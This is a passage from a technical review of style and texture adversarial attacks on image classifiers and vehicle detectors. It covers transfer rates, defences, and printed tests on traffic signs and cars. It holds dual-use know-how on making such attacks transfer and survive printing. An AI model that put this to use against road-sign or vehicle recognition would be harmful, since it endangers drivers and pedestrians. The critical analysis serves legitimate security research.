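The two teams may have used different versions of these networks, so small differences mean nothing. But tAdv seems to transfer about as well as simple noise attacks that already existed when it came out, and nowhere near as well as current ones. (The noise attacks here all used the limit of 16 steps, at which the noise can be visible.)

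### Results against defences

In the 2020 tests, tAdv seemed fairly robust to JPEG compression and feature squeezing. With colours reduced to 4 bits, for example, 62.8% of its pictures still caused errors, compared with 28.6% of BIM's.

These results show that tAdv's pattern survives processing better than faint noise does, which makes sense because its changes are larger. They don't really test transfer, because the classifier behind the processing was still ResNet-50, the network Bhattad and colleagues had used to compute the attack.

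Jiang and colleagues ran a harder test, computing every attack on ViT-B and then trying it on other networks with defences. tAdv produced an average error rate of 17.4%, the lowest of the nine attacks they list, compared with 6.9% for unaltered pictures. On a vision transformer with adversarial training, tAdv raised the error rate only from 8.4% to 11.3%. With DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the picture first, the rate rose from 15.4% to 21.2%.

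Jiang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are ineffective against unrestricted attacks. This fits ACA and APA-GC, which averaged 57.5% and 70.2% success against the defences. It doesn't fit tAdv, but the defences were not the main reason tAdv did poorly, because it averaged only 24.5% from the same surrogate without them.

tAdv wasn't last on every defence either. With JPEG compression it caused errors on 17.8% of pictures and cAdv on only 11.1%, although cAdv makes broad, smooth changes that one would expect to survive compression more easily.

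### Why might tAdv transfer so poorly?

tAdv probably transfers poorly in large part because it isn't designed to transfer. It takes its adversarial gradient from one unmodified surrogate and stops after a few steps. ACA and DiffPGD-MI both use momentum, and APA adds further techniques to stop the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely. Removing two such techniques cut APA's success on other models by more than a third but hardly reduced it on the surrogate.

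tAdv's own results also suggest that stopping early costs it something. At the usual texture weight, one round of 14 steps scored 10.9% on ResNet-152, and up to three rounds scored 15.2%. Raising the texture weight from 250 to 1,000 brought these figures to 19.1% and 22.3%. Success on ResNet-50 was at least 99% in all four settings, so the extra steps and texture gained almost nothing there but doubled the score on the unseen network.

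This is also some evidence that the texture helps the attack rather than only disguising it, since more texture works better on another network, although the total change is larger too. Enough texture from the target class can affect unfamiliar classifiers, as PatchAttack's visible squares did, though PatchAttack could query the classifier it was attacking. tAdv may add too little texture to affect other networks, and otherwise rely on a perturbation that works mainly on the surrogate.

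tAdv has too much freedom to fit the surrogate, because it can adjust each of about 150,000 pixel values. NCF has far fewer choices. It identifies regions such as sky or cars, picks a set of colours for each from real photographs of the same kind of thing, and merges these sets into one target palette. It then recolours the picture by applying the same 3-by-3 matrix and colour shift to every pixel. NCF tries 50 random palettes, keeps the one that most misleads the surrogate, fine-tunes the matrix using gradients, and repeats the whole search ten times.

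With so few numbers to adjust, NCF can't build a detailed pattern around one network's quirks. It fooled the surrogates less often than tAdv did, between 74.5% and 93.2% of the time, but transferred better. Less overfitting seems to explain part of this, but NCF's larger, better-chosen colour changes must also contribute, because ColorFool also only recolours regions and it transferred worse than tAdv from three of the four surrogates. ColorFool protects areas where people would notice odd colours, such as skin and sky, and finds its colours by random trials alone. NCF's colour changes also made its pictures the easiest for people to spot in the *SCOOTER* study.

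Pan and colleagues argue for changing only the broad, low-frequency part of a picture. Their argument would explain why tAdv transfers poorly, because tAdv mostly adds fine patterns.

But in their own ablation, restricting the attack to low frequencies didn't make it transfer better. It lowered average success from 67.1% to 64.4%, or from 67.3% to 65.0% when combined with their memory-saving method. The restriction did make the changes less visible, so it may still give a better balance between strength and appearance. Noise attacks are also evidence against this theory, because pixel noise is usually fine-grained, yet OPS still fools unseen networks more than 90% of the time.

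Liang and Xiao argue that how well noise attacks transfer depends on the surrogate's style features. Their method, StyLess, inserts an extra layer near the start of the surrogate. The layer changes the mean and standard deviation of every feature channel, much as AdaIN does in style transfer, so the rest of the network receives the same picture in a different "style". At each step, StyLess creates ten versions of the surrogate with random settings for this layer, keeps only those that still classify the original picture correctly, and adds their gradients to that of the unmodified surrogate.

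The idea came from watching the losses during an ordinary attack. As the attack went on, the loss of the unmodified surrogate rose much faster than the losses of the restyled versions. Liang and Xiao infer that the attack was increasingly exploiting style features that belong to that one surrogate. Including the restyled versions in the objective narrowed the gap and helped considerably:

| Noise attack, from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | Without StyLess | With StyLess |
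|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 46.2% | 68.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 59.2% | 78.9% |
| MI-FGSM with three input-variation methods | 95.5% | 98.8% |

It also raised the success of a strong noise attack on Google's image-labelling service from 75.6% to 85.2%.

The improvement is clear, but its cause is less certain. An attack computed on one network tends to work better on that network than on any altered copy, so the widening gap could be ordinary overfitting. Showing that style is the cause would require a comparison with copies altered just as much in a way that doesn't change the channel statistics.

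StyLess also bears only indirectly on texture attacks. "Style" here means the surrogate's internal statistics for the victim image, not a texture copied from another photograph, and Liang and Xiao tested only noise with a size limit. But their method changes only the adversarial gradient, so an attacker could use it in tAdv without changing the texture loss. That would show whether the weakness comes from the adversarial part.

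### Style transfer as a way to vary the input

Style transfer can help a noise attack without restyling the final picture. The Style Transfer Method (STM), which Wang and colleagues include in their benchmark, mixes the current picture with restyled copies of itself and computes gradients on the mixtures. The attacker hopes that noise that works on many variations of the picture will also work on many models.

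Wang and colleagues' published averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Leaving it out gives these averages over seven ordinary networks and five defences:

| Attack | What varies | Average on other models |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 33.1% |
| Admix | Mixes in pictures from other classes | 53.0% |
| STM | Mixes in restyled copies | 70.9% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 71.9% |
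| DeCoWA | Warps the picture | 72.9% |
| OPS | Combines random changes to the picture and the attack | 90.4% |

STM more than doubles the success of plain MI-FGSM, so varying the style clearly helps. But shuffling blocks or warping the picture works just as well, which suggests that transfer depends on having enough variety and that style isn't a special weakness. This is another reason to be cautious about Liang and Xiao's explanation.

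The benchmark has no results for tAdv or AdvCam, because they don't fit its limit of 16 steps per pixel value. Its results give some support to the approach of STAR, the style attack that looks for pictures that still fool the surrogate after a small change that works against the attack. RAP, an older noise attack, uses much the same idea and had an average success rate of about 50% on other models, compared with 33% for MI-FGSM. These results don't show whether the idea helps as much when the attacker also has to match a style.

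### A feature-space attack designed to transfer

The best evidence that changes of style can transfer comes from Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. They started from the feature-space attack (FSA), which shifts a picture's channel statistics, and added techniques from noise attacks:

- They computed the attack on three surrogates together (a Swin transformer, a ResNeXt and a ResNet-50).
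- Before computing most gradients, they resized and padded the picture at random.
- They used momentum.
- They raised the permitted strength in five stages and stopped once three further networks, the *validation models*, had lost enough confidence in the correct label.

The last step sets a separate limit for each photograph, so those that are harder to misclassify get larger changes.

The test model was Inception-ResNet-v2, which labels 99.9% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so nearly every error came from the attack. The original FSA fooled the three surrogates 54.2% of the time and the test model 12.4% of the time. The full new version, GA-DMI-FSA, fooled the surrogates 95.5% of the time and the test model 58.3% of the time.

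Most of the gain came from simple techniques. Random resizing and padding brought the transfer rate to 48.3%, momentum raised it to 51.3%, and the validation models added the final seven points, with slightly larger changes on average. These versions didn't all use the same strength, so the steps aren't strictly comparable. The original FSA also had trouble fooling its own surrogate models, so part of its failure on the test model wasn't due to poor transfer.

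The 58.3% figure slightly overstates how well the attack transfers. Liu and colleagues tried several confidence thresholds on the test model and kept the one with the best combined score, which an attacker without access to the target couldn't do. The new version also allowed large changes. It could multiply each channel statistic by up to 3.5, whereas the original limit for untargeted attacks was 1.5.

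Its results on defended models are more striking. The table shows how many pictures each model still labelled correctly. The noise attack, GA-DTMI-FGSM, uses similar transfer techniques and the same validation models.

| Target model | Unaltered | Noise attack | GA-DMI-FSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AT (adversarially trained) | 66.9% | 64.7% | 28.5% |
| ResNet-152 (adversarially trained) | 67.6% | 65.1% | 37.4% |
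| ResNeXt-101 (adversarially trained, with denoising layers) | 80.3% | 78.7% | 47.8% |
| Network trained on heavily altered pictures | 96.1% | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Swin-L (ordinary training) | 99.1% | 66.6% | 61.8% |
| Large EfficientNet | 99.5% | 81.3% | 86.0% |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped the noise attack but gave far less protection against the style attack, because it prepares a network for small pixel changes and not for changes of style. The two attacks did about equally well on the other three models, so the style attack isn't stronger in general.

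The *SCOOTER* study seems to contradict this, because an attack of the same name fooled its adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 3.6% of the time. One likely reason is that *SCOOTER* used photographs that its classifier labelled correctly with high confidence, while the adversarially trained models in Liu and colleagues' test misclassified 20–33% of the unaltered pictures and probably had low confidence on many more. The attacks may also have differed in strength.

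FSA doesn't copy a texture from a chosen source, so its success doesn't prove that tAdv or AdvCam could do the same. But the techniques that raised its success rate from 12% to 58% could also be used in those attacks. Random resizing, momentum and extra surrogates affect only the adversarial gradient, which tAdv and AdvCam also compute at every step. An experiment could test this by running tAdv with these additions and its texture loss unchanged, then measuring how often it fools unseen networks and how natural its images still look.

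## Do the attacks work on printed and photographed objects?

In the tests described so far, the classifier received the exact digital file the attacker made. When an attacker alters a real object instead, the printer and the camera both change the picture before it reaches the classifier. This usually erases small alterations. Large alterations can survive, but people notice them, so the attacker has to disguise them.

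### What a camera does to small changes

Distance is the simplest problem. If an attack raises one pixel by 10 steps and lowers its neighbour by 10, the changes cancel out when the camera is far enough away to merge the two into one pixel. A different angle moves and distorts the pattern, and the light and the camera's sensor alter its colours.

Printing can change an object's colours by more than a noise attack does. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the first 3D-printed adversarial objects. They found large colour errors even in good printers and allowed for shifts of up to 38 steps in each colour channel, whereas a common limit for noise attacks is 16. They also found that a pattern generally has to change the object more to work under a wider range of conditions. For example, a pattern that only has to withstand rotation can be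 fainter than one that must also withstand shifting and resizing.

### Averages and worst cases

The usual remedy is to simulate the camera during optimisation. Athalye and colleagues call their version *Expectation Over Transformation* (EOT). At each step, the computer applies random rotations, lighting changes and similar transformations T to the altered picture x′, and adjusts the picture to reduce the average of

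−log p_target(T(x′)) + λ · distance(T(x′), T(x))

The first term rewards the target class. The second keeps the altered picture's colours close to the original's after both pictures undergo the same transformation.

On 1,000 flat pictures, EOT produced the target class in 96.4% of simulated views. On 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%. Athalye and colleagues then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each from many angles:

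| Printed object | Target class | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

These are strong results for targeted attacks on real objects, but EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the simulated range.

AdvCam also simulates rotation, resizing and colour shifts (which stand in for changes in light), and places the result on random backgrounds photographed in the real world. Duan and colleagues describe the technique as similar to EOT "but without expectation". Their printed formula minimises

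L_style + L_content + L_smooth + max over T of λ · L_adv(o + T(x′))

where o is a random background. The plus sign presumably means pasting the picture onto the background, since adding the pixel values would give a double exposure. The three disguise terms apply to the untransformed picture, whereas EOT measures visible change after each transformation.

The maximum makes the optimiser work on whichever condition currently defeats the attack most clearly. Suppose that two patterns give these gaps between the raw scores of the correct label and the target class, where a negative gap means that the target is ahead:

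| | Front view | Side view | Dim light | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | −8 | −7 | +3 | −4 | +3 |
| Pattern B | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Averaging the gaps favours pattern A, although it fails in dim light, while the worst-case rule favours B, whose target label outscores the correct one in every condition. AdvCam's targeted loss is this same gap and has no lower limit, so a huge margin in one view could make up for a failure in another. EOT's loss, −log p, can't fall below zero, so it has less of this problem. Under the worst-case rule, though, if the simulated range includes a condition in which no pattern could work, the optimiser may concentrate on that condition and do little to improve the others.

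It isn't clear that AdvCam searches for the worst case, though. Duan and colleagues call T a random transformation and don't explain how they find the maximum. If the program draws one transformation per step, then over many steps it approximates the average across transformations, and the method is much closer to EOT than the formula suggests.

### AdvCam's photographed tests

Duan and colleagues tried three scenarios:

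- **Tree bark.** A wood-like pattern, meant to blend in with a tree, gets the label "street sign".
- **A jersey.** A cartoon logo on the shirt changes the label from "jersey" to "Irish terrier". The researchers present this as a way to protect the wearer's identity.
- **A street sign.** Three kinds of stain change the label from "street sign" to "barbershop".

The paper describes printing the patterns and taking 20 photographs at various angles and distances, but doesn't say whether that means 20 per pattern or 20 in total. It shows successful examples but gives no overall success rate, even though it defines one for physical tests. Even if all 20 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, and photographs of one print taken with one phone aren't independent trials.

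The comparison with PGD noise supports the claim that printed changes must be large. In the bark scenario, PGD worked only when each pixel value could change by up to 128 steps, half the full range, which made the noise obvious. On the jersey it failed even at that limit. But Duan and colleagues don't say whether they gave PGD the same simulated conditions as AdvCam, and without those conditions PGD would have been at a clear disadvantage.

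In the published photographs, the examples look much more natural than the noise or the garish patch. The human ratings of AdvCam came from digital pictures, so they don't show how people would judge the printed objects.

### TSEP-Attack and the rim of a sign

TSEP-Attack, which Ji and colleagues introduced in December 2025, alters a band around the rim of a traffic sign. This leaves the number or symbol that drivers look at uncovered, whereas stains across the sign can cover it. A segmentation model finds the sign's outline, and the altered band covers less than 10% of the picture on average.

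TSEP-Attack uses the sign as its own texture source, whereas AdvCam would bring in a foreign style such as rust. Its Gram-matrix loss compares the new band with the original, using early layers of VGG-19. Other terms match the colour and the mix of coarse and fine detail, and discourage noise. The adversarial loss lowers the raw score of the correct label, averaged over four random transformations as in EOT, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and modest changes in size, brightness and contrast.

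Matching the sign's own texture makes sense, but a painted rim is often nearly plain, so it has little pattern to hide an attack in. The colour rule is also rather loose, because one of its main penalties starts only at a colour difference of 12, while differences of 10 or more are clearly noticeable on the scale that Ji and colleagues cite.

The attack was tested on 265 pictures of traffic signs from 53 classes, all of which the four attacked networks had labelled correctly. Any wrong label counted as a success. The physical test used daylight photographs of printed patterns computed on GTSRB-CNN, a network designed for traffic signs.

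| Network | Digital attack computed on this network | Printed attack computed on GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.2% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 51.7% |

The paper's text switches MobileNetV3's and ResNet-18's digital figures. The digital figures are the highest rates reached during 100 rounds of training, so they somewhat overstate performance. The lowest rates ranged from 31% to 52%.

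In a separate digital test, the patterns fooled other networks up to 74.0% of the time, though patterns computed on the other three networks rarely fooled GTSRB-CNN. This test used only pictures that had already fooled the network the pattern was computed on. If an attack fools that network on 84% of pictures, and 74% of those pictures also fool another network, it fools both on about 62% of all pictures.

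The printed results are encouraging for an attacker. All four networks correctly labelled the photographs of the unaltered signs, so the patterns caused the errors. But Ji and colleagues printed the examples that had transferred best, which probably raised the rates for the other three networks. All four percentages are multiples of 1/60, so the test may have used as few as 60 photographs.

The conditions were also mild, as the camera was 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and at most 15 degrees off centre, and the researchers cropped each photograph before classifying it. Angle made little difference, but the attacks succeeded less often at greater distances. The A4 prints were smaller than real signs. At 1.5 metres, a print 21 centimetres wide looks about as large as a 60-centimetre sign at 4.3 metres, a distance a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in about a third of a second.

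The texture loss's contribution is unknown because Ji and colleagues didn't test the attack without it. Removing this Gram term might make the attack stronger, make the band more conspicuous, or change very little. TSEP-Attack's SSIM of 0.929 doesn't show the loss's effect either, because the attack leaves most of each picture unchanged.

### Vehicles that match their surroundings

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, restyle a whole vehicle. One version matches the vehicle to its immediate surroundings, and the other makes it resemble something common in that kind of scene, so a boat on a lake might look like water. The second version is more practical for a moving vehicle, which would otherwise need repainting whenever its surroundings changed.

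This attack targets object detectors rather than classifiers. A detector has to find each vehicle and draw a box around it. The attack fine-tunes an image generator in two stages, first to copy the style while preserving the vehicle's structure and then to fool the detector. The style loss compares average feature values instead of Gram matrices.

The table shows the average precision of one detector, Faster R-CNN, on ordinary photographs (COCO) and aerial ones (LINZ). A perfect score is 100, and a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Fang and colleagues adapted AdvCam and Diff-PGD to attack detectors.

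| | COCO, nearby style | COCO, scene style | LINZ, nearby style | LINZ, scene style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.6 | 85.6 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| AdvCam | 64.7 | 66.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Diff-PGD | 61.1 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.4 |
| New method, style only | 67.2 | 65.1 | 92.4 | 77.2 |
| New method, full attack | 15.0 | 16.6 | 18.3 | 27.5 |

The new method is far stronger than the older two. On COCO, restyling without an adversarial loss lowered accuracy about as much as AdvCam did with one, so a changed appearance alone can cause some of the errors. The adversarial stage still accounts for most of the full method's effect. In a human study, people usually chose the new method's vehicles as the best match for the reference style. In the scene version, they chose them 85.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for Diff-PGD and 3.0% for AdvCam. The study didn't measure whether anyone would notice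 the camouflage.

For their physical test, Fang and colleagues projected 15 pictures onto 3D-printed models in near-darkness, rather than painting a vehicle, and photographed the models with a phone placed close to the projector. They report 100% success, but a detection counted only if the detector's confidence exceeded 0.948 for the aerial pictures or 0.806 for the others. Some camouflaged vehicles still got confidence scores of up to about 0.7, so a system with a lower threshold might have detected them.

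The fixed camera also meant that the test didn't cover changes of viewpoint, the hardest part of the problem. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model viewpoint changes, 3D geometry or materials. A pattern that fits a car in one photograph may look wrong or stop working from another angle.

Methods that do use a 3D simulation also work less well on physical objects. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested vehicle camouflage on a 1:18 scale model from various angles and distances, and got success rates between 66% and 73% across three groups of detectors. The rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes.

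### From staged photographs to road safety

The photographs by Duan and colleagues support the claim that a disguised pattern can survive printing and still fool a general-purpose image classifier in some views. This is much narrower than their conclusion that AdvCam poses "ubiquitous threats" to systems based on neural networks. The tests of AdvCam and TSEP-Attack used single photographs and no driving system, so they don't show that either attack affects a car's behaviour.

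Tests of defences can be just as small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test on a speed limit sign with printed patches, photographed at four distances up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the new defence did so in 12. The improvement is large, but all 16 cases involve the same attacked sign.

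A car also has several chances to read a sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three earlier attacks designed to hide stop signs or speed limit signs on four recent car models from popular US brands. None of the attacks copied a style. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked against the same car's stop-sign recognition in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

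One likely reason is that three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after it disappeared, and cleared it only when they drove past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. If it succeeds 80% of the time in each of five independent stretches of road, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For RP2, one of the attacks tested, Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 56.8% per frame even with access to the detector's gradients, but estimated only 6.6% for the whole approach.

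Memory can also help an attacker, because a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. A 20% chance in each of five stretches gives a 67% chance overall. AdvCam and TSEP-Attack are meant to change a sign's label, so a car might remember either a correct reading or a wrong one. The outcome would depend on how the car handles conflicting readings, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

Recognition errors may not change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks could make a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time without affecting the full system of tracking, planning and control.

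*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), however, reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions, and Wang and colleagues' two successful attacks worked every time on the car they affected. The danger therefore seems to depend heavily on the car and the sign. To measure it for texture and style attacks, researchers would need to drive several car models past full-size disguised signs on a closed track, with plain stains of the same size as a control.
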